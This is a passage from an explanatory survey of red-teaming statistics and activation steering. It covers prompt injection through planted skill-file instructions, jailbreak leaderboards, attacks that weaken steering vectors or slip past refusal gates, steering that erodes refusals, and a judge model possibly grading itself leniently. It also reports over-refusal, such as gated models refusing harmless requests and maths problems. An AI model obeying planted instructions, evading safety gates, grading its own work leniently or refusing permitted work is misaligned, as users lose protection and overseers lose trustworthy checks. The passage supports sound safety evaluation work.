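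Bhatti and Vaddina provide a good test of the formula. They analysed published runs of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. In these runs, an attacker tried to make the agent leak data by planting instructions in a file the agent loads to learn a skill. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 170 of 360 comparable runs (47%). Each of four policy settings reduced this to zero in 130 episodes. The settings were asking the user for confirmation, denying network access, auditing code before running it, and reviewing the plan a second time.

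These can't be added up to 520 failed attacks, because all four settings ran on the same 130 episodes and success against one setting is weak evidence of the rate for another. With n = 130, the bound for each setting is about 2.3%. (Bhatti and Vaddina give 2.8% because they use a two-sided interval, for which the rule is roughly 3.7/n.) But the 130 episodes came from only 30 rerun indices, the numbers that identify repeated runs in the data. If episodes with the same index always had the same outcome, there would be only 30 independent trials and the bound would be about 10%. The right bound may lie between 2.3% and 10%, or it may be higher, because the episodes cover only five combinations of model and attack text. If the combination determined the outcome, the bound would be 45%.

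Many of the zeros are also no evidence about the defences. In 30 of the 130 episodes there was no undefended run to compare with, and in another 30 the attack had never worked without a defence. Most of the remaining 70 were compared with undefended runs under different conditions. The attack succeeded in 70% of undefended runs recorded as multi-turn but only 23% of single-turn ones, and just 10 of the defended episodes were multi-turn. After also matching on whether runs were single-turn or multi-turn, Bhatti and Vaddina had 10 informative episodes left, with an upper bound of 31% on the attack's success rate.

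This bound assumes that the judge would have noticed a success. If the judge recognises a share s of real successes, zero recorded successes in n trials give a bound of about 3/(n·s), so missing half of them doubles the bound. Nobody measured s here. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the model under attack in 60 of the 130 episodes. In the undefended runs, it recorded an attack success rate of 26% on itself and 58% on the other four models. It may have been the safest model or judged its own responses leniently, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

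### When the attacker chooses the inputs

Even a correct bound limits only the average success rate over the red team's mix of inputs, and an attacker has no reason to keep to that mix. In undefended runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the same data, four of the five attack texts never succeeded in a total of 210 episodes. A test with only those four would give a bound of 1.4% by the 3/n rule, but the fifth text succeeded in 88% of its 90 episodes. The texts were also used in different scenarios, which may account for part of the gap, but an attacker can choose the scenario too.

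None of the four policy settings faced an adaptive attack, and there are signs that one could work. A denied network connection should leave an error message, but Bhatti and Vaddina found no trace of a mechanical block in any of the 520 defended episodes. They did find language from the policy in 86 of them. The agents seem to have read the policy, recognised the attack and declined. If so, the settings worked much like an instruction in a prompt. Whether an agent recognises an attack depends on what the attacker writes. When an attacker who knew the target was GPT-5.4 chose the attack text that had worked best in earlier runs, the share of attacks the model flagged fell from 22.6% to 3.0%. The other four models' flag rates did not fall.

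An attack can lower the flag rate and still reduce harm. Bhatti and Vaddina recombined the logged runs into a system that passes a task to a second model whenever the first flags nothing. In that system, the same attack reduced estimated harm by 4.9 to 10.6 percentage points, but only because one of the possible second models resisted the texts the attacker had switched to. Without that model, estimated harm rose by 2.3 to 8.9 points. A red team therefore has to attack the whole system and measure the harm at the end.

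*False Floors* is mainly about a related mistake in testing routers, programs that send each request to whichever of several models they predict will handle it most safely. Researchers compare a router with the best single model, which one major benchmark picks using the test results themselves. Bhatti and Vaddina examined 44 models on 393 harmful requests, holding back some categories of request at a time. With hindsight, they could always find a model that gave no harmful replies in the held-back categories. The model with the best record on the other categories, which a developer would actually have chosen, gave harmful replies 11.3% of the time. This gap depends heavily on the judge, and was 9.2 points by one of the two judges alone and 1.2 by the other. When the requests were split at random instead, the gap was at most 3 points. A good record therefore carries over fairly well to similar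 requests but much less reliably to new kinds, which attackers will look for.

### Success per attempt, success within k attempts, and cost

A red team can report the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of k attempts does, or the cost of finding an attack that works. If attempts are independent and all have the same success rate p, then

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

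The AI security company Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. The table shows three models it reported on in November 2026 and what the formula would give for 50 attempts.

| Model and report date | Chemical, 1 attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, 1 attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
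|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, 17 November | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

The figures for 50 attempts look alarming even where those for one attempt on the same models look reassuring. The conversion between them is rough because the formula treats every attempt as having the same independent chance of success. If 1.4% of attacks always work and the rest never do, the formula gives too high a figure for repeating a failed attack 50 times, which would achieve nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal would succeed more often than the formula predicts.

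Gray Swan's public red-teaming contest of 16 to 27 November 2026 suggests that success is very unevenly spread among participants, so the average success rate doesn't describe the typical participant or the best ones. Participants sent 5.7 million messages and 2.8% of them produced a break, with rates from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every message had a 2.8% chance, a participant who sent the average of more than 1,200 messages would almost certainly have produced a break, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants did. Many of the others may have sent only a few messages, but skill and choice of target probably matter too.

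Estimating the cost of a successful attack avoids having to choose k. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cyberattacks. The researchers randomly combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 attacks and had an experienced red-teamer assemble another 500. To save money, they first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain, then ran the promising ones on 24 more, and finally tested those that still looked promising on all 72.

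They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026 and Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, for which they give a cost of more than $14,200. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain. The technical report supports only a weaker claim, because it counts jailbreaks that work in at least one domain and lists none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

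The $14,200 is a cost estimate based on the 3/n rule. When no attack works, Timm and colleagues substitute 3 for the unknown number of working attacks and calculate how long the search would then take. The same figure appears for biological requests to Grok 4.5, although that model was cheap to break in every other domain. The figure therefore reflects how far the testers searched more than how strong the defence is. It also holds only for an attacker who searches the same way. The test excluded all attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues expect to work best against the most robust models. The announcement warns that the result "is not a certificate of safety". Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, wrote that researchers consistently find ways around the safeguards of frontier models. Gleave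 is FAR.AI's chief executive and a co-author of the leaderboard report.

The price also depends on who is attacking. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of random attacks built from the same techniques. For Gemini, an attacker who skipped the cheap first trial would pay about $3,300 in the median domain instead of $393. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking models than as actual prices.

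The judge's errors add more uncertainty. In a sample of 600 replies, it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the other replies. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, below the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed a third, so even an attack that always worked would score only 67%. The misses can't be quite that even, because ten of the expert's attacks on the older Grok 4.3 counted as universal in biology. Still, the zeros in biology are weaker evidence than those in cyberattacks, where the judge missed 11%. The miss rate is unknown for the best-defended models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because none of their 200 replies in the sample was a real jailbreak.

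## Steering vectors when the input is changed on purpose

A steering vector is fixed, but the activations it acts on depend on what the customer types. So a vector that makes the shop's assistant refer one customer to a pharmacist may have little effect when another customer asks the same question in different words. An attacker can search for wording that weakens the vector. Le and Le tested how well such a search works, using four ways of computing the vector, three attacks, six behaviours and five open models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters.

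The behaviours are personas, such as conscientiousness, a wish to improve oneself or a readiness to build alliances. Each persona comes with 1,000 yes/no questions from a set published by Anthropic. The target answer is the one that fits the persona. Le and Le used 800 questions per persona to compute the vectors and attacked 100 others.

### Four vectors and three attacks

The first of the four methods is the difference of means. The second, principal component analysis (PCA), takes the direction along which the recorded activations vary most. The third, inference-time intervention (ITI), trains a classifier on the activations to separate wanted from unwanted examples and uses the classifier's weights as the vector. The fourth, ODESteer, makes a change that depends on the input instead of using a fixed vector. It estimates which direction would make the current activation look more like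 the wanted examples and moves the activation that way in small steps.

The attacks were originally built to fool text classifiers. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, TextBugger also misspells them, and BERT-Attack hides a word and uses a small language model to fill the gap. All three search for edits that lower the probability of the target answer while keeping a similarity score high enough to suggest that the meaning is unchanged. The attacker doesn't need gradients but does need to see that probability, which a public website may not show.

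### Steering gain and its two rates

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. The logit difference compares the two answers:

d = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer)

If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of the target answer is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), so d = 0 means 50%. The steering gain is what the vector adds to d on the same text:

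gain = d(with steering) − d(without steering)

Le and Le call a question steerable if the vector pushes the model towards the target answer. Their directional robustness rate is the share of steerable questions that remain steerable after the attack. Their strength reduction rate is the share on which the attack reduces the gain. A robust vector has a high directional robustness rate and a low strength reduction rate.

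In an invented example, the question is whether a customer should see a pharmacist, and the target answer is "yes". On the original text, steering raises d from 0.4 to 1.4, a gain of 1.0, and the probability of "yes" rises from 60% to 80%. After an attacker changes a few words, steering still raises d, from −1.8 to −1.0, a gain of 0.8. The probability of "yes" nearly doubles, from 14% to 27%, but the attack counts as a success because 27% is below the 30% threshold.

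In the same example, the gain on three more questions goes from 1.0 to −0.4, from 0.60 to 0.59 and from 0.5 to 0.7. The gain stays positive on three of the four questions, so the directional rate is 75%. It falls on three of the four, so the strength reduction rate is also 75%. The strength reduction rate counts a drop of 0.01 the same as a drop of 1.4.

### What the attacks did

The largest drop that Le and Le emphasise is in the directional rate of the PCA vector for self-improvement on Qwen3-14B, which fell from 0.74 to 0.10. This is a drop of 64 percentage points, or 86% of the original rate, though their abstract describes it as a drop of up to 64%. Their appendix includes a slightly larger drop of 65 points, for the difference-of-means vector on the same model.

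These are the extremes of 120 combinations of model, method and persona. In 56 of them the rate fell by at least 10 points, and in 41 it stayed the same or rose. Averaging the published rates over methods and personas shows how much depends on the model:

| Model | Directional rate, clean | Directional rate, attacked | Strength reduction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 42% | 59% |
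| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 50% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66% | 34% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57% | 48% | 57% |

Le and Le conclude that steering weakens on nearly every steerable input. This is roughly true of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-14B, but Qwen3-4B's strength reduction rate is slightly below 50%. A harmless edit would produce a rate of about 50%, because any change of wording moves the gain a little, and random movement would lower it about half the time. The finding that no extraction method was consistently robust is better supported, since each of the four methods lost at least 40 points in at least one case.

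If the directional rate covers only steerable questions, it should be 100% before the attack, but the published clean rates run from 17% to 97%. The directional rate can't cover all the test questions either. With the PCA vector on Llama-3.2-3B, the attacks succeeded on 88% of the questions about maximising one's impact. Le and Le attacked only steerable questions, so at least 88% must have been steerable, but the clean directional rate is 50%. The attack success rate and the directional rate must therefore use different criteria.

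Many of the clean rates are almost exactly 50%, which Le and Le interpret as steering at chance level. A vector that only pushed the model towards "yes" would also give 50% if "yes" were the target answer to half the questions. Such a vector would never have represented the persona, so there would have been no control of the persona for the attack to break.

### Did the attacks break the steering or the model?

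The search minimises the probability of the target answer, which depends both on the vector and on how likely the model is to give that answer without steering. An edit that makes the answer less likely without steering can therefore lower the probability even if the vector works exactly as before.

Attacking the unsteered model too would separate the two effects, but Le and Le report unsteered models only on the original questions. Even from those figures, steering appears to have contributed little of the probability that the attacks removed. Their appendix gives the target answer's average probability for 21 of the 30 pairs of model and persona. Steering raised it by at most 0.15, while the attacks lowered it by between 0.31 and 0.82. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, the target answer for the self-awareness persona had a probability of 0.93 without steering and 0.94 with the difference of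 means. The attacks lowered it to 0.15.

One reason may be that the steering was too weak. Le and Le used a strength of 1 for all three methods that add a fixed vector, and the PCA and ITI vectors have a length of 1. Activations differ so much in scale between models that a single strength can't suit them all. In a later study of steering towards refusal, the strengths that worked best on four models ranged from 0.25 to 550.

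The low probabilities after the attack are also partly due to the stopping rule. The search stops as soon as the probability falls below 0.3, so every successful attack ends below that value, however high it was at first. Most of the averages after the attack lie between 0.10 and 0.30, which shows that the search usually reached its stopping point, but not how much lower it could have pushed the probability.

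Some edits may have changed the right answer. A model that fills a gap in a sentence can suggest an antonym as easily as a synonym, and a similarity score doesn't always detect the difference. If "I enjoy planning ahead" becomes "I avoid planning ahead", a conscientious persona should change its answer.

The two rates based on the gain avoid part of this problem, because they compare steered and unsteered scores on the same edited text. The fall on Qwen3-14B is therefore evidence that wording can reverse a vector's effect. In some settings the gain was negative on around 90% of the attacked questions. An attack that minimised the gain directly would probably find worse cases, and nobody could attribute its successes to the edits changing the model's answers regardless of steering.

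### The best layer moves

Developers also have to choose the layer at which to add the vector. A tool called LayerNavigator scores every layer using the activations from the training examples and picks the most promising one. Le and Le applied their attacks to all the training examples, computed new vectors and ran the tool again. According to their abstract, the chosen layer moved by up to 17 layers. Their tables include larger shifts, the largest being an average of 21 layers across the three attacks for ITI on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Many other shifts were one or two layers.

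Changing the tool's choice of layer does no harm if steering works as well at the new layer as at the old one. Le and Le therefore tried every layer to find the one where steering was strongest. After the attack, the tool's choice was further from this layer in 86 of 120 combinations and closer in 25. On Qwen3-14B it was further away in 23 of 24 combinations, but on Qwen3-4B it moved closer more often than further away. Distance in layers is only a rough guide to lost steering, because two distant layers can work about equally well.

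This attack requires editing the examples the shop uses to compute its vector, but customers can change only their questions. The result matters more for a developer who collects such examples from public sources, or whose examples are worded differently from what customers write.

As a possible defence, Le and Le also computed vectors from the edited training examples and tested them on attacked questions. For the difference of means and PCA, the new vectors recovered some of the lost steering on the medium and large models, mostly without weakening it on clean questions. ITI improved less and ODESteer hardly at all. LayerNavigator often failed to find the layer where the new vectors worked best, so a developer relying on it would miss part of the benefit. The defence is also untested against an adaptive attack, since the test questions had been edited to defeat the original vectors.

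### Adding a gate

Conditional steering adds a gate, which applies the vector only when the activations suggest that the topic calls for it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a version called CAST. It uses a second vector c, the condition vector, which they compute from contrasting requests. For refusals they used 4,050 harmful requests and as many harmless ones. The steering then becomes

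h' = h + g·a·v

where g is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut. In its simplest form, the gate opens when the activations h point closely enough along c:

|h·c| / (‖h‖·‖c‖) > θ

The left side is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two, and θ is a threshold that the developer sets. (Lee and colleagues also squash the numbers before comparing them, and at some layers the gate opens below the threshold.) Suppose c is (1, 0) and θ is 0.5. An activation of (3, 4) scores 3/5 = 0.6, so the gate opens. An activation of (3, 6) scores 3/6.7 = 0.45, so it stays shut. The component along c is 3 in both cases, but in the second the rest of the message adds a larger component perpendicular to c, which lowers the score.

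A gate can fail by staying shut on a medical question, so the customer gets the unsteered assistant, or by opening on a question about a parcel, so the customer gets a referral to a doctor. An attacker who wants a diagnosis will try to cause the first error, and a saboteur will try to cause the second. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which used the official code for CAST, that code checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt, so a reply that drifts into medical advice halfway through can't open the gate.

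### How often the gate is wrong

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *PatchBench*. For each model, they collected 50 harmful requests that it had answered and checked the answers by hand. Another language model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each request, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless neighbours. Five neighbours kept the structure of the request and five reused its alarming words. For the shop, a harmless neighbour of "how much ibuprofen should I take?" might be "how much tape should I buy?" or "do you sell ibuprofen gel?"

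They tested each model without steering, with a refusal vector that was always on, and with CAST, which used the same vector at the same strength behind a gate. This design makes it possible to estimate how often the gate was wrong. If it stays shut on a share m of the harmful requests, and these are no different from the others, then

refused with gate = (1 − m) · refused when always on + m · refused without steering

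For Llama-3.1-8B, 81.5 = (1 − m) · 88.4 + m · 31.2, which gives m = 12%. The same calculation for harmless requests gives the share on which the gate wrongly opened. In the table, each group of three figures covers no steering, steering always on, and CAST, in that order. The last two columns are estimates calculated from these figures.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) | Gate shut on harmful requests | Gate open on harmless requests |
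|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 95.6 / 82.5 | 98.6 / 66.8 / 82.4 | 24% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 / 89.9 / 67.5 | 99.2 / 63.2 / 91.4 | 39% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 / 88.4 / 81.5 | 97.1 / 47.8 / 70.8 | 12% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 / 87.1 / 58.5 | 98.8 / 28.4 / 76.8 | 42% | 31% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the gate seems to have opened on about half of the harmless neighbours. On Gemma-3-4B, it missed about four in ten harmful requests. These estimates would be inaccurate if the gate tended to open on exactly the requests where steering changes the reply, but they show why a gated vector can do worse on both harmful and harmless requests. CAST refused fewer harmful requests than the always-on vector and more harmless ones than the unsteered model.

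Canesse and colleagues tuned the gate's threshold on requests of the same types as those in the test, and nobody searched for wordings that would keep the gate shut, so an attacker would presumably get past it more often than the test requests did.

The results on harmless neighbours also depend on how the neighbours are written. When Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o write them instead, the share that Llama-3.1-8B with CAST did not refuse fell from 70.8% to 60.6%. The gate brought no benefit on Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model. With the vector always on, Llama-4-Scout responded to 94.5% of harmless neighbours and refused 62.5% of harmful requests. CAST raised the first figure only to 94.6% and cut the second to 44.6%.

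A general test of ability would have missed most of the damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, CAST lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.07 points and Gemma-3-4B's by 0.52. On the harmless neighbours, it lowered their scores by 26.3 and 22.0 points. Exam questions look nothing like the requests the gate should catch, so they rarely open it. The shop would learn much more from asking its assistant about ibuprofen gel and knee brace sizes than from giving it a history exam.

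But a badly placed gate can also open on material unrelated to its purpose. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that models with CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems. On Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. *AlphaSteer* proposes a method that competes with CAST, and its CAST gate had different settings from the one in *PatchBench*. The two results suggest that a gate's behaviour on unfamiliar topics depends heavily on how it was fitted.

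### Gates for single neurons

CAST adds the whole steering vector when its gate opens. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) add gates for individual entries of the activation list, which they call neurons. The first gate is fixed in advance and excludes neurons whose values hardly differ between wanted and unwanted text. The second checks each remaining neuron at every token and allows steering only if the neuron's current value is more typical of unwanted text. For example, if a neuron averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with the same spread, the second gate opens when the neuron's value is above 1.

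The methods were compared at the strength that removed the most toxicity without raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. On Gemma-3-4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.70% with CAST, and 2.14% with CAST and the neuron gates. Adding the neuron gates to DSAS, which replaces CAST's on-off gate with a sliding scale, lowered the toxicity rate from 3.52% to 0.48%. The neuron gates helped less on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, lowering the rate from 3.56% to 2.12% with CAST and from 4.06% to 2.32% with DSAS.

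These results come from a fixed set of prompts chosen to draw out toxic text. Fereidouni and colleagues didn't test an attack aimed at the gates, and their design gives such an attack more targets. In the example above, an input that moves the neuron from 1.1 to 0.9 switches off its share of the steering, although the text may be as toxic as before. Unlike CAST's single check, checking at every token can start the steering when a reply turns toxic midway. Whether this benefit outweighs the added exposure to attack is an open question. The gates also assume that wanted and unwanted text are equally likely. Fereidouni and colleagues note that a developer expecting attacks might want the gates to open more readily, which would also steer more harmless text.

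### How the model was trained to refuse

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) varied the model's safety training rather than the input, and kept the steering method constant. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways each. Plain fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate good answers. Reasoning fine-tuning adds an explanation of why a request is safe or harmful. Preference training, by a method called ORPO, teaches the model to favour a good answer over a bad one. They then added a refusal vector and tested the models on 250 jailbreak prompts from a fixed set.

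The place where they added the vector mattered. They compared the layers where harmful and harmless requests differ most, which they call recognition layers, with the layers that have most influence on the refusal itself, the execution layers. The figures are for steering towards refusal:

| Model and training | Fall in attack success, recognition layers | Fall in attack success, execution layers |
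|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, plain | 8 points | 4.6 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning | 18.8 points | 5.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B, plain | 28.2 points | 10.8 points |

Reasoning fine-tuning more than doubled the effect of steering on Gemma at the recognition layers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the written explanation may amplify the vector's effect, since the steered model writes a judgement about the request before it answers. The vector would then act on both the judgement and the answer.

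Side effects varied by model. Gemma's score on 200 MMLU questions hardly changed under steering. After plain fine-tuning, Llama's score fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a low steering strength and to zero when the strength doubled. Guessing among four answers would give about 25%, so the steered model had probably stopped giving usable answers. After reasoning fine-tuning, Llama did slightly better, scoring 24.5% at the low strength and 4% at the higher one. Steering Qwen at the recognition layers, where it worked best, also lowered the MMLU score, so a developer who looked only at the fall in attack success would overrate the vector.

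Training made a larger difference than the vector did. On a bigger sample of the same jailbreaks, attacks on Gemma without steering succeeded 44.2% of the time after plain fine-tuning, 38.6% after reasoning fine-tuning and 3.4% after preference training. However, the preference-trained model refused about 31% of harmless but alarming-looking requests. Steering it away from refusal reduced this to 20.4%, with only a small rise in attack success.

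Not all of this difference comes from the training method, because preference training needs pairs of answers and so used different data. Each model also had only one size. Still, the results mean that a developer can't rely on a steering test from one version of a model for the next. If the shop's supplier retrains the model, a vector made the same way may have a weaker effect, or the same effect with worse side effects.

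### Models that notice steering

Somebody who runs a copy of the shop's model could also use steering as an attack, by adding a vector that pushes the model towards wrong answers. A model that detected the vector might be able to resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested this in *Steering Awareness* by fine-tuning seven open models to report whether somebody had added a vector to their activations, and which concept it stood for.

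The models learned to detect steering. The best, Qwen2.5-32B, reported it in 95.5% of trials with concepts absent from its training and named the right concept in 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected steering in 43.3%. No model reported steering in trials without a vector. Detection depended on the vector's direction. Gemma 2 9B easily detected vectors that pointed roughly the same way as those in training, but it detected only 1% of vectors computed by PCA, even at the same length.

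Training the models to detect steering didn't help them resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed vectors that pushed the models towards a particular wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions. All five models they tested gave this wrong answer more often after the detection training, by between 4 and 25 percentage points. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

Part of this rise comes from the scoring, which counts an incoherent reply as a failure to steer because it doesn't contain the wrong answer. Strong steering made the original models incoherent, which lowered their measured rate, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5-32B's replies were incoherent.

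The second test used harmful requests and a vector that pushed Qwen2.5-32B towards compliance. The detection-trained version complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every steering strength. But without steering, it complied with 23% of the requests, compared with 1% for the original. About 22 points of the gap therefore come from fine-tuning having weakened its refusals, and the other 10 to 14 appeared only under steering.

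Fonseca Rivera and Africa give two explanations. The model may use one pathway to report the vector and another to write its answer, so that reporting the vector does nothing to counteract its effect on the answer. The fine-tuning may also have overwritten knowledge and safety training. Gemma 2 9B fits the second explanation, since it showed the largest rise in wrong answers and its score on mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Comparing these models with others fine-tuned equally long on an unrelated task would help distinguish between the explanations. Neither explanation rules out training a model to resist steering, but that training would have to reward correct answers under steering. These models were trained only to report it.

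## How steering one behaviour weakens a model's refusals

When Le and Le edited questions without changing their meaning, the steered behaviour failed. Control can also fail when steering works as intended, because the vector weakens another safeguard. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses too many harmless questions, so its developers add a vector that makes it more willing to answer. Customers get more help with knee braces, and the assistant does very well on every test of the steered behaviour. But a customer who asks how to get strong painkillers without a prescription may now get an answer too. The developers will only discover this if they test the assistant's refusals with the vector switched on.

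### Steering for harmless purposes

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered three open chat models towards two ordinary goals. They computed a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. They computed a format vector from 400 requests with and without an instruction to reply in JSON, a text format that software can read. The attacker could only send messages and read replies.

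Both vectors had the intended effect. On Gemma-7B, the share of replies in valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%. On Llama-3-8B, those refusals started at only 2% and fell to 0%.

Xiong and colleagues then sent the models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. The compliance vector raised the share that Llama-3-8B answered from 2% to 38.5%. (A table in their appendix gives 4% and 36%.) Even the JSON vector raised the share on Llama-2-7B, from 0% to 11.5%. They also ran CoP, an attack program that repeatedly rewrites a request based on the model's replies. On Llama-2-7B it succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The unsteered model was already easy to break, but steering cut the attack's failure rate from 23% to 11% with the JSON vector and 5% with the compliance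 vector.

Steering raised the success rates of two similar attacks, PAIR and TAP, by smaller amounts in tests on 50 requests. With PAIR, the JSON vector raised the rate from 10% to 14%, a difference of only two requests that could be due to chance.

The measured size of the loss also depends on the judge. On harmful requests from another set, SorryBench, compliance steering lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one judge and from 86% to 30% according to another. The two judges' refusal rates differed widely even before steering.

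The choice of steering strength probably exaggerated the harm. Xiong and colleagues looked for a strength that kept answers good and refusals rare, but they counted refusals of harmful requests, and a developer would want to keep those refusals. They tuned the strength on Llama-3-8B and then used the same value for all three models.

### Why testing with plain harmful requests is not enough

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found that sending a steered model harmful requests and checking that it still refuses can miss most of the damage from steering. They steered four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse fewer harmless requests that look dangerous. Then they tested the models on 100 harmful requests, both as written and combined with 25 jailbreak texts from a public collection. Their safety score is 1 minus the harmfulness score that the classifier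 Llama Guard 2 gives a reply.

The table shows the results for difference-of-means steering, before and after:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety score, harmful requests as written | Safety score, with jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
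| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the loss is 4 points on plain requests and 28 on jailbreak texts. Gemma-2-2B even looks slightly safer after steering when it is tested only on plain requests. Tests of general ability would not have revealed the problem either, because scores on MMLU and school mathematics problems did not fall by a statistically significant amount, except with one method on Qwen2.5-7B.

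Goyal and Daumé also tried four other steering methods, and all of them lowered the jailbreak scores of all four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores fell by 19 to 30 points. The paper reports this as a drop of 35% to 55%, relative to the starting score of 0.55.

Steering can also weaken safeguards other than refusals. In a second experiment, the researchers steered models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models did so, but irrelevant or misleading text also caused them to make mistakes more often.

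### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) propose in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that a steering vector for JSON affects refusals because such vectors happen to point partly against the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that strongly influences whether a model refuses. They compute this direction by subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones.

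Suppose activations have only two entries. The first tracks how much the reply will look like JSON, and the second tracks refusal, so the refusal direction is r = (0, 1). The model refuses whenever the second entry is above 1. The developers' JSON vector is v = (2, −0.4), which points mainly towards JSON and slightly away from refusal. Its cosine with r is −0.4/2.04, or about −0.2.

A developer can remove the overlap by subtracting the part of v that lies along r:

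v′ = v − (v·r)·r = (2, −0.4) + 0.4·(0, 1) = (2, 0)

The table follows two harmful requests through the example, at a steering strength of 1:

| Harmful request | No steering | With v | With v′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | (1, 3), refused | (3, 2.6), refused | (3, 3), refused |
| With jailbreak text | (1, 1.3), refused | (3, 0.9), answered | (3, 1.3), refused |

The plain request starts so far above the threshold that it stays above it after losing 0.4. The jailbreak text has already brought the other request close to the threshold, so the vector pushes it below. This would explain the pattern Goyal and Daumé found. They plotted the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and saw that jailbreak texts moved harmful requests towards the harmless ones. In the example, v′ also solves the problem completely, and it doesn't weaken the JSON effect.

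Li and colleagues tested the idea on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they used the contrastive method of Panickssery and colleagues to compute nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They sent the steered models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another standard set, both as written and inside two fixed templates. One template specifies how the reply must begin, and the other rules out the usual refusal wording.

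Steering usually changed the attack success rate on plain requests by less than 15 percentage points, but some traits raised it by more than 30 points when the templates were used. The largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they are differences between two rates and so are percentage points. Steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness had an unusually large effect on plain requests, raising the success rate from 4% to 42%, while the average change for that model on such requests was 3.3 points.

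A trait's name is a poor guide to how steering towards it affects jailbreaks. Steering towards sycophancy made jailbreaks more successful, which seems natural since it makes a model more agreeable. But steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights also made them less successful, but it made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

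### How well the overlap explains the harm

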